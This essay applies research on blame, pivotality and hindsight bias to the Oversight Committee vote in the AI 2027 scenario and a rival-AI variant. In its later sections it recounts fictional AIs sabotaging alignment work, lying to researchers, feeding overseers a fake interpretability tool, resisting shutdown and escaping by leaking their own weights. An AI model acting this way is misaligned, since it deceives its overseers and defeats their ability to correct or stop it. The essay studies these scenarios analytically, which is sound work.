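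On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

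The White House was considering turning the Accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The Accord covers more companies, including Musk's, than Amodei's own commitment does, but it doesn't require any of them to slow down. If the companies ever promised to slow down, the Accord's auditors could perhaps check whether they kept that promise.

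In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposal, so far only an outline, would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A law would bind all the American companies at once, so none would have to trust the others to go first. It wouldn't bind Chinese companies, and Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

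The AI Futures Project wants a much larger group to act. Its plan, *AI 2040*, depends on a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and in the open. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants the companies to share everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work. If China agreed, the slowdown would answer the objection about China. Neither government has adopted the plan, and Kokotajlo told Axios he thought it worth recommending even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might help each government learn of the other's accidents, but it wouldn't show how fast the other was developing AI.

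## Why the last visible choice looks decisive

When many people's choices combine to produce an outcome, observers still tend to treat one choice as decisive, often the last one they saw. Psychologists and economists have studied this habit for decades. They have also studied the opposite habit of looking back at an outcome and feeling that nobody could have changed it.

### Two cards of the same colour

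Suppose John and Michael each draw a card, from separate decks, and win a prize if the colours match. John draws red, then Michael draws black, so they win nothing. When researchers ask people to imagine the pair winning, most people imagine Michael drawing red. They also expect Michael to feel guiltier and John to blame him. But John's card mattered just as much, because the colours would also have matched if he had drawn black.

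In a 1990 study of this effect by the psychologists Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram, participants played students who read an article and guessed which questions a teacher would ask about it. If they guessed wrong, they were more critical of a teacher who had written the questions after they guessed than of one who had written them before. When participants played the teacher, they chose easier questions if the student had already prepared, presumably because they feared blame.

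Barbara Spellman's *Crediting Causality* (1997) proposes that people credit each event according to how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. John and Michael start with a 50% chance of winning and still have it after John draws red. Michael's black card reduces that chance to zero, so he gets all the blame.

On this account, people won't always choose the last event. Suppose a board has a 5% chance of cancelling a launch. A technician's report raises the chance to 85%, and the vote raises it to 100%. The report gets credit for 80 of the 95 percentage points, and the vote for 15. Earlier researchers had found that people choose the last of several independent events but the first event in a causal chain. In four experiments with college students, Spellman found that this way of assigning credit fit people's judgments in both cases.

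The order in which actions are described can also affect blame. In three of the experiments in *The blame game*, readers blamed the person whose action was described first more than the person whose action was described last, regardless of which action happened first.

A change in probability measures how much an observer has just learned, which may be very different from how much another choice would have changed the outcome. John's card did not change the odds, yet a different card from him would have won the prize. Still, the last person to choose sometimes does have more leverage. If Michael could see John's card before choosing his own colour, he could guarantee a win, and John could not. The tenth member of a committee split 5–4 is in this position. So before concluding that the last person to act settled the matter, we should ask whether they knew what the others had done and were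 free to respond to it.

### Blame for completing a majority

In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of six. In each group, three voters decided by majority how to split 30 points. They could take nine points each and leave one for each of the three receivers, or give everyone five. They voted one after another, and the whole group could see each vote. One receiver could then give up one point to take up to seven points from the voters. The table shows the average number of points receivers chose to take from each voter when the unequal split won.

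| Votes, in order | First voter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 |
| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 |
| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 |

In every row, the voter who completed the majority lost the most points. Bartling and colleagues call this voter pivotal, in the sense used in the Shapley–Shubik index. The but-for test does not single out this voter, because in each of the three 2–1 votes, either of the two people who chose the unequal split could have changed the result by voting the other way, if the other votes had stayed the same. No single voter could have changed the result of the unanimous vote.

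Receivers therefore punished two people differently even though the result depended equally on both. The difference was clear only when the voter who completed the majority also voted last. When a third voter was still to come, the averages were 1.92 and 1.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A voter who goes last in a tied vote knows that her choice will decide the result, while the first voter can only guess. That is a decent reason to blame the last voter more, so the extra punishment doesn't prove that receivers misunderstood who could have changed the outcome.

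Receivers also cared about what voters had tried to do. A first voter who chose the unequal split and was then outvoted lost 1.33 points on average, even though the vote had no effect on the result. Voting for the unequal split while the result was still open explained 25% of the variation in punishment, while completing a majority for it explained 12%. In a model that included all the explanations, completing the majority added about 0.4 points to the punishment.

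Some voters seem to have anticipated this. Of the 72 voters, 43 always chose the unequal split when they voted last and the decision was theirs. But nine of those 43 voted for the equal split when they went second and the first voter had already chosen the unequal one, which left the third voter to complete the majority and take the blame. Second voters who did this ended up with an average of 7.75 points, compared with 7.10 for those who completed the majority themselves. The person who appears to have made a decision may therefore have been left to make it by someone who wanted to avoid the blame.

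Later experiments only partly support the finding about blame. In *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, Kraus (2023) did not find the extra punishment for the pivotal voter. The unkindness of a vote explained the punishment instead. The study wasn't an exact replication, because Kraus had changed the game, for example by making one of the two splits the default.

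*Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2025) used groups of five voters and five recipients, and allowed some recipients to reward voters as well as punish them. On average, recipients gave extra blame or praise to the voter who completed the majority, but not to the voter who had started it. But individuals varied a lot. Some hardly punished or rewarded anyone, some concentrated on the pivotal voter, and others went mostly by how each person had voted. Eye-tracking didn't show recipients looking more at the pivotal voter. If they looked at anyone more, it was the first person to vote for the winning side.

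The participants in this experiment were students too, playing for small sums with strangers. They also knew all the rules and every vote. Someone judging a real board usually has to guess what each member would have done, which leaves more room for error.

### People who seem important beforehand

A person can also seem responsible because of their role. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) proposes that people judge a team member's responsibility by pivotality and criticality. Pivotality, which builds on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, is whether the member made a difference to the outcome. Criticality is how important the member seemed before anyone acted.

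An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose a team passes a test only if Ana succeeds and at least one of Ben and Cal succeeds too. All three fail. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, Ana and Ben each have a responsibility of 1/2, because each could have changed the result only if one other person had also succeeded. Ana was more critical, though, because the team could have passed without Ben but not without her. If people also consider criticality, they should hold Ana more responsible than Ben.

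Lagnado and colleagues ran an experiment that varied both factors, and the results supported the model, which also fits earlier findings. They separate causal responsibility from blame. In a British case they discuss, police marksmen were causally responsible for a barrister's death but not legally responsible, because they had fired in reasonable defence of themselves or others. The punishments in the Zurich game could reflect judgements of causal responsibility, blame or both.

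A chief executive who must approve every project is in Ana's position, at least inside her company, so there is good reason to try to persuade her before she decides. But her importance there doesn't make a rival any less likely to build the same system.

In 1985 James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich introduced the "romance of leadership", which *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Romance of Leadership* (2007) describes as a tendency to attribute a company's performance to its leaders and disregard other possible influences. Their archival studies and experiments suggested that people attribute performance to leaders most when it is extremely good or bad.

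Jones and Olken estimate the effect on economic growth at 3.8 percentage points for chance and 2.1 for a change of leader. If both effects follow bell curves, the best estimate of the leaders' share of any change in growth is 2.1² / (2.1² + 3.8²), or about 23%. That is roughly half a point of a two-point change and 2.3 points of a ten-point change. So it's reasonable to think that a change of leader did more in the extreme case, but it would be a mistake to give the leaders a larger share of the change, because luck also tends to be extreme when results are.

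Meindl and Ehrlich later reported (1987) that people viewed organisations more favourably when they attributed the results to leadership. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues (2023), in *The Romance of Leadership*, tried to replicate this with male and female leaders and with both successes and failures, but their results did not support it. This is a reason for some caution about the wider theory, though the study did not directly test the 1985 claim about extreme results.

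### When an outcome seems to have been coming all along

In these studies, people give too much weight to one choice or one person. Hindsight can have the opposite effect by making the outcome seem inevitable, so that the choice hardly seems to matter.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some weren't told how the war had ended. The others were in four groups, and each group read a final sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so the sentence was false for three of the groups.

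Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among students who didn't know the ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and groups. In every one, those who were told an outcome gave it a higher chance, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He called this tendency "creeping determinism".

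Which facts the students thought mattered also depended on who they believed had won. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. Someone who reads the history of an AI company after learning how it ended could similarly see the memos that pointed towards that ending as the most important.

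Revising a probability after learning what happened is sometimes reasonable. If the British won, perhaps their army was stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff's other two experiments are therefore better evidence of a mistake. In one, 80 students were told an outcome but had to answer as if they didn't know it, and their estimates for it were still 9.2 points too high. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of people who didn't know the ending, and those who had been told an outcome raised their guesses for it by 8.7 points.

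In a separate study, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. For the events they thought had happened, they later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Fischhoff compares looking back from an outcome to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost.

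The effect was modest, however. Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending thought it had been certain. Most still believed something else could have happened, but thought it less likely than they would have if they hadn't read the ending.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, in 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), one of the failures, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference in its main comparisons and a combined effect of only 0.12. The other failure is so similar in title and wording that it may report the same data.

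Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), draws on a much larger body of research, which has found hindsight bias in settings such as medical diagnosis, patent disputes and court cases. The bias is very likely real, though its size clearly varies. According to the review, warning people about it has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it.

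OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman is a good case to test this on. Ilya Sutskever's testimony suggests that the staff revolt surprised him, though it can seem inevitable now that we know Altman was back within days. Sutskever testified two years later, so hindsight may have affected his account too, and a message he wrote that week would be better evidence.

### Spelling out what could have happened

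Historians and foreign-policy experts know far more about the past than Fischhoff's students knew about Nepal, but their judgements also depend on how the question is framed. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked such experts about events that might have gone differently. Experts who believed in general laws of history, and who liked to settle on an explanation, were more likely to deny that an outcome they could already explain had been a close call.

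In their experiments, Tetlock and Lebow also had experts consider the alternatives in detail. For the Cuban missile crisis, for example, they broke "a more violent ending" down into several kinds. The experts then judged a more violent ending more likely than when they considered it as a single category.

An invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose an expert thinks the crisis had an 80% chance of ending peacefully and a 20% chance of ending in violence. Asked about four kinds of violence separately, she gives them 12%, 9%, 7% and 5%, which add up to 33%. With the 80% for peace, her probabilities now total 113%, so she must have made a mistake, but we can't tell where. She may have forgotten some of the ways war could have started, making 20% too low, or each kind of war may have seemed more likely than it was once she pictured it.

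Readers of a detailed scenario go through much the same exercise. The scenario describes one possible future within a vague category such as "AI goes badly", with dates, meetings and motives. Each detail can make the story easier to believe, but every further event that has to happen makes the whole story less likely. If a story needs ten events, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

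Scenario writers also choose which alternatives to spell out. When a scenario has two full endings that begin with the same vote, as *AI 2027* does, readers can picture how the vote could go either way and what would follow. It is harder for them to picture a different outcome for an earlier meeting described in one line, even if a different choice there would have changed more. The vote may then look decisive largely because it is the only choice with two written endings.

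This is an inference, since Tetlock and Lebow's experts were judging past events. Detailed scenarios can still be useful. Someone who thinks competition between companies leaves no room for choice may have failed to imagine the alternatives, and a good scenario could correct that. The best protection against giving one story too much weight is probably to write several, with different turning points, and to check that the probabilities of all the endings add up to 100%.

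### How much an impression should count

None of these experiments can show whether a particular decision mattered. Fischhoff points out that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or that it was 98.6%. We can rule out only 100%, because no such war happened. If people tend to see the last choice as decisive, they will do so whether or not it was.

We can still use an unreliable impression if we give it the right weight. Suppose one in five boardroom votes changes what follows, and observers call a vote decisive in 80% of the cases where it was and 60% of the cases where it wasn't. When they call a vote decisive, they are right 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48), or 25%, of the time. Their impression raises the probability from 20% to 25%, so it is weak evidence that the vote changed what followed.

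The feeling that nothing could have changed an outcome should be assessed in the same way. If half of all outcomes were fixed, and people have this feeling about 70% of the fixed outcomes and 50% of the others, the feeling raises the probability that an outcome was fixed from 50% to only 58%.

Before voting, each member of a committee could write down how likely the outcome they fear would be after a yes and after a no. These estimates could be wrong, but they would be better evidence than later impressions because nobody could have adjusted them to fit what happened. If every member's two estimates were nearly the same, the committee would not have expected its decision to matter much.

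## Testing the branch point of AI 2027

The ten members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* leave no such estimates, so we have to infer from the plot how much their vote mattered. Because Kokotajlo and colleagues invented both the vote and its consequences, we can't learn from them how much leverage a real committee would have. But we can check whether the committee has as much leverage within the story as its place at the branch point suggests.

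### What happens before and after the vote

| When | What happens | Who could most easily have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Safety researchers circulate a memo about Agent-4 and urge the company to stop using it | The researchers, and the company's leaders, who are interested but keep it running |
| October | A whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times | The whistleblower |
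| October | The public, Congress and foreign governments react with alarm | Nobody alone |
| October | The White House sets up the Oversight Committee | The President and his staff |
| October | The chief executive proposes a compromise | The chief executive |
| October | The committee votes 6–4 | One or two members of the majority, depending on the rule for ties |
| November (race ending) | The company starts using Agent-5 and gives it more autonomy | The committee and the company's leaders |
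| November (race ending) | China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI | China's leader |
| November (race ending) | The President nods when the company's leaders ask why they should stop while winning | The President |
| December (race ending) | Humans probably have their last plausible chance to keep control | Anyone who could still get the AI switched off |

The memo depended on Agent-4 being caught. In the story, an older model called Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught it. Without the memo, there would have been no leak and probably no vote. They also don't know how much effort or expertise a leading company would put into looking. So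 the manager who set the budget for monitoring Agent-4 may have had more leverage than anyone on the committee.

The leak also might not have happened. During security checks in May, the company fired some employees who sympathised with AI safety because they might become whistleblowers, but at least one person willing to leak kept their job. Without the leak, the White House might still have stepped in, because officials were already nervous about the speed of progress. But it would probably have acted later, and by September the company's AIs were making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

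The White House then chose who would sit on the committee. It considered replacing the chief executive with someone it trusted, but backed off after employees protested. The employees had no vote on the committee, but their protest kept in place the person who would propose the compromise.

### Influencing the vote without casting one

Both endings follow from the same memo, leak and backlash. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the committee members' own fears of misalignment, but the committee already faced that pressure and had those reasons for fear before the story split. The scenario doesn't explain the vote to continue, so readers can't tell why the committee voted differently in the two endings.

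The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario makes this harder to work out. In the summary, researchers discover before the split that their AI has been lying about interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. In the full scenario, they catch Agent-4 in those lies only after the vote to slow down. A committee that already knew about the lies would have had much better grounds for slowing down.

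One possible explanation for the two votes is that the committee faced different options. Agenda-setting is control over which options people vote on, and in what order. Imagine that the ten members have these preferences:

- Four would most like to stop using Agent-4. They would accept the chief executive's compromise over carrying on unchanged.
- Three would most like the compromise, and would rather stop than carry on unchanged.
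- Three would most like to carry on unchanged, and would accept the compromise over stopping.

The committee votes 7–3 to stop when the alternative is carrying on unchanged, but 6–4 for the compromise when the alternative is stopping, even though no member has changed their mind. The chief executive could have produced the second result just by offering the compromise, with or without a vote of their own. In the race ending, the promised safety measures don't work, so the three members in the middle end up with something close to the option they liked least.

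The worried researchers could have used the same tactic. The complete stop they ask for doesn't happen immediately even when the committee votes to slow down. The company leaves Agent-4 running, locks the shared memory that its copies use to communicate, and brings in several dozen outside experts to investigate. It shuts Agent-4 down only after they find more evidence. Each ending therefore starts with a compromise. Offering the milder plan to a wavering committee might have achieved more than arguing harder for a complete stop.

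People can also influence a vote by controlling what the voters know. Consider a committee member who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an AI is misaligned, and who will vote to stop it if her estimate rises above 60%. Each alarming test result triples her odds that it is misaligned, and each reassuring one divides them by three. After two alarming results and one reassuring one, her odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, and she votes to stop. If whoever prepares her briefing leaves out the two alarming results, the same correct reasoning leads her to 25%, and she votes to continue.

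In the race ending, Agent-5 does this to the whole committee. It prevents any evidence from appearing that would make the members stop, and it builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee still has its formal powers, but Agent-5 has a great deal of control over how the committee uses them.

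### From the vote to the ending

The members have no names or histories, so it is hard to judge whether other people in the same seats would have voted differently. The company's seats go to its leaders, who have bet heavily on these systems, and the officials come from an administration focused on winning an arms race. Most of the likely replacements would probably have voted to continue, so it would have been harder to find replacements who would vote the same way for the members who voted to slow down.

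*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a further reason to think so. The writer doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the story. People used to managing humans would conclude that the AI needs better oversight, rather than that the company needs to build a different kind of mind, so the chief executive's compromise would appeal to them.

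After the vote to continue, other people could still have changed course. In November, the company debates alignment and control before it starts using Agent-5, then separately decides to give it more autonomy. The President could also have accepted China's offer that month. Even in December, humans could probably still "pull the plug", which is partly why Agent-5 avoids an open coup. If each of the three November decisions had a 20% chance of going the other way, and any one of them would have prevented the disaster, the vote to continue would have led to disaster only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

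The President's nod may have mattered more than any committee member's vote, because the committee controls only one company, while a treaty could have stopped the Chinese project too. China's leader is frightened by his own experts' case that AI is misaligned, and most of the American public supports negotiating. But the American government repeatedly passes up such deals. Chinese overtures fail in August, before the story splits. In the slowdown ending, China wants a mutual slowdown in December, but the diplomats' debates produce no agreement. Two months later the President again chooses to beat China rather than make a deal. This consistency suggests another president with the same advisers might well have nodded too.

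The vote to slow down works only if many other things also go right. The outside experts have to expose Agent-4's lies. The alignment team has to find a training method that works, which it does by January 2028. The President has to persuade the heads of rival American companies to give up their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. MIRI's essayist thinks this ending contains many "wildly optimistic miracles" and that only the race ending is realistic. The essayist expects Agent-4 to foresee that the committee might shut it down, perhaps because it has read *AI 2027*, and to prepare an escape.

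DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings. Humanity survives the slowdown ending because OpenBrain has a loyal AI that is more powerful than DeepCent's and can bargain from strength. Without the extra computing power, a slowdown might have put DeepCent in front. The essayist expects any side that stops alone to be overtaken, and thinks only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work. So the committee may have had a lot of leverage over what OpenBrain did in October but much less over whether humanity survived.

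The committee's vote may have had even less effect on who holds power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing *AI 2040* on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. For someone whose main concern is that ordinary people keep some control over their future, both votes lead to a bad outcome. Changing that outcome would have required a different choice about who commands the AIs. In the slowdown ending, the committee settles that question after the vote, when it puts itself in charge.

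### Why the story splits there

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular outcome. They scrapped the story and started again many times before they had a version they found plausible. They then wrote a more hopeful ending "from the same branching point", looking for the path most likely to leave humans in control.

The race ending is a guess at what would follow a vote to continue, while the slowdown ending is a guess at how humans would stay in control, assuming they do. The slowdown ending therefore tells us little about how often a vote to slow down would lead to that result. If humans kept control 30% of the time after a vote to slow down and 10% of the time after a vote to continue, voting to slow down would raise the chance of keeping control by 20 percentage points. That would be very important, but a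 reader who compares an ending in which everyone dies with one in which people settle the solar system could easily think the difference was 100 points.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they explored many other branches, aren't particularly attached to this one, and would love readers to write their own, starting wherever they think the story first goes wrong. They don't claim to have searched for the moment when one person's choice would matter most.

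The AI Futures Project does have some evidence about other moments. According to its *About Us* page, its staff have run more than 30 games of a tabletop exercise in which 8 to 14 people play out the story from April 2027, six months before the vote. They start there because it is the last period of the scenario that feels to them close to a robust prediction. Every game has gone differently, but most have ended with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments let the leading company take power, and in a few games there was a world war.

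This suggests that the players' choices after April rarely prevent superintelligence, but may affect who controls it and how much damage is done along the way. The AI also follows human intentions in some games and not in others, so we can't attribute all the differences to the human players. A record of which decisions preceded which endings would be more useful here than another written scenario, although players in a four-hour game may take risks that real officials would not.

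### When rivals are a month behind

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) covers the same year under different assumptions. A participant in a training programme for alignment researchers wrote it with help from the *AI 2027* team. In this version, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

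When the researchers circulate their memo in late September, Agent-4 begins its escape by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. A whistleblower leaks the memo on 10 October, and OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory under public pressure, without a committee vote. The President then orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the White House decides it can't let a probably misaligned AI keep running, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. By then the leading Chinese AI has become Agent-4's ally. On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries start using it. Humanity survives, but the two misaligned AIs end up with the rights to three quarters of space.

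This changes most of the conditions for leverage. The President alone makes the formal decision, so no majority is needed. Because the evidence is ambiguous, another president might well have decided differently. OpenBrain obeys the order, but the order fails because copies of Agent-4 are already out of reach. The leak also has less effect because it now comes after the theft.

Close competition gives OpenBrain less influence over whether someone builds a dangerous AI, because any of its rivals could overtake it within weeks. But it also lets the President give up Agent-4, because Elaris has another model that is nearly as capable and, as it turns out, trustworthy. That model exists partly because of a choice Elaris made in the spring. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph had switched to a faster kind of AI reasoning that humans can't read, but Elaris kept its model's reasoning in readable text for the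 time being, mainly to protect its reputation for reliability. If it had copied the others, there might have been no trustworthy American model in October. That product decision may have mattered more than the President's order, though few readers would pick it as the turning point.

We can't tell how much of the new outcome comes from the closer race and how much from Agent-4's resistance, because the scenario changes both at once. It also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Two more versions, each with only one of the main changes, would help show what the committee's leverage in *AI 2027* depends on.

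### Multiplying the conditions

A rough calculation can show how quickly leverage shrinks as the conditions accumulate. Take a committee member who is thinking of voting to slow down instead of to continue, and suppose that:

- there is a 25% chance that her vote changes the committee's decision;
- if it does, there is a 50% chance that the decision holds for long enough to matter;
- if it holds, there is a 30% chance that nobody else builds a dangerous AI anyway.

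The chance that her vote prevents a dangerous AI is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 4%. These numbers are invented, but none is especially pessimistic. Even a 4% chance matters a great deal when the stakes are this high.

This figure is the leverage of her choice. To estimate how much it matters that she holds the seat, we would also multiply by the chance that her replacement would have voted the other way. If that chance is 50%, the figure drops to about 2%.

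| What changes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 3.75% |
| Her vote is certain to be decisive | 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 15% |
| The decision is certain to hold | 0.25 × 1 × 0.3 | 7.5% |
| Nobody else could build a dangerous AI | 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 | 12.5% |

The chance of casting the deciding vote is the smallest number, so it has the most room for improvement. It is also the number we know least about. If the same news sways all ten members, that chance could be 0.4% instead of 25%, and the final result would be 0.06%. A member can't do much about how evenly her colleagues are split, apart from persuading them, so she might have more success working for a treaty. If a treaty raised the last number from 0.3 to 0.8, the result would go from about 4% to 10%.

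The same method shows why a president with sole authority may have little leverage in the rival-AI scenario. The President's order is certain to be the formal decision, so the first number is 1. But if there is only a 20% chance of containing Agent-4 and a 15% chance that nobody else builds a dangerous AI, the product is 3%, which is less than the committee member had with one vote out of ten.

Multiplying the chances gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. Suppose the evidence against Agent-4 is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, the three chances are 45%, 80% and 50%, because the same evidence worries the committee, the staff and the Chinese government. If it is weak, they are 5%, 20% and 10%. The averages are 25%, 50% and 30%, just as before. But the member's chance of preventing a dangerous AI is 18% when the evidence is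 strong and 0.1% when it is weak, or about 9% on average. Multiplying the averages gives 3.75%, less than half of that.

Like the earlier estimate of how long a rival would take, the product leaves out how well people use a delay and whether the lead passes to a more reckless developer. It also includes only the effect of a member's vote. If she proposes a better compromise, or asks for test results missing from her briefing, she may change several votes.

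### In defence of the vote

A scenario with two endings has to split somewhere, and Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that much of their project's value comes from being concrete. They could have written that society was a little more cautious in one future than in the other. That would have been safer but far less useful, because nobody could have argued with it in detail. The *MIRI* essayist, for example, could not have objected that Agent-4 would see the shutdown coming.

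A close vote is also a reasonable way to represent many small differences. A slightly clearer memo, a better-rested official, or a sharper question from a senator could each have changed a vote or two. On this reading, the 6–4 votes mean that by October the decision could have gone either way for reasons too small to list. The missing explanation for the two votes is then much less of a problem, because no single cause was responsible.

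October is also a sensible time for the split, because the public knows about the danger by then and humans can still do something about it. In May the characters would have had less evidence to argue about, and by 2028 Agent-5 would have been choosing most of it.

This is a good defence of the vote as storytelling and a fair defence of it as a forecast that things could go either way, but it doesn't support using the vote to decide whom to influence. If the vote stands for a hundred small differences, the people behind those differences share the influence over the outcome, and most of them aren't on the committee.

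### A checklist for any scenario

1. Before looking for the decisive moment, write down which outcome you care about.
2. List the decisions before and after the branch point, and who could have changed each one.
3. Compare the endings up to the moment they split. If nothing differs, look for an explanation of why the decision does.
4. Find out who chose the options and who chose the evidence that the deciders saw.
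5. Work out who could still reverse the decision, and until when.
6. Identify who else would bring about the same outcome, and how much later.
7. Check why the writers put the split where they did.
8. Estimate how often each choice would lead to a good ending, instead of comparing the two endings on the page.
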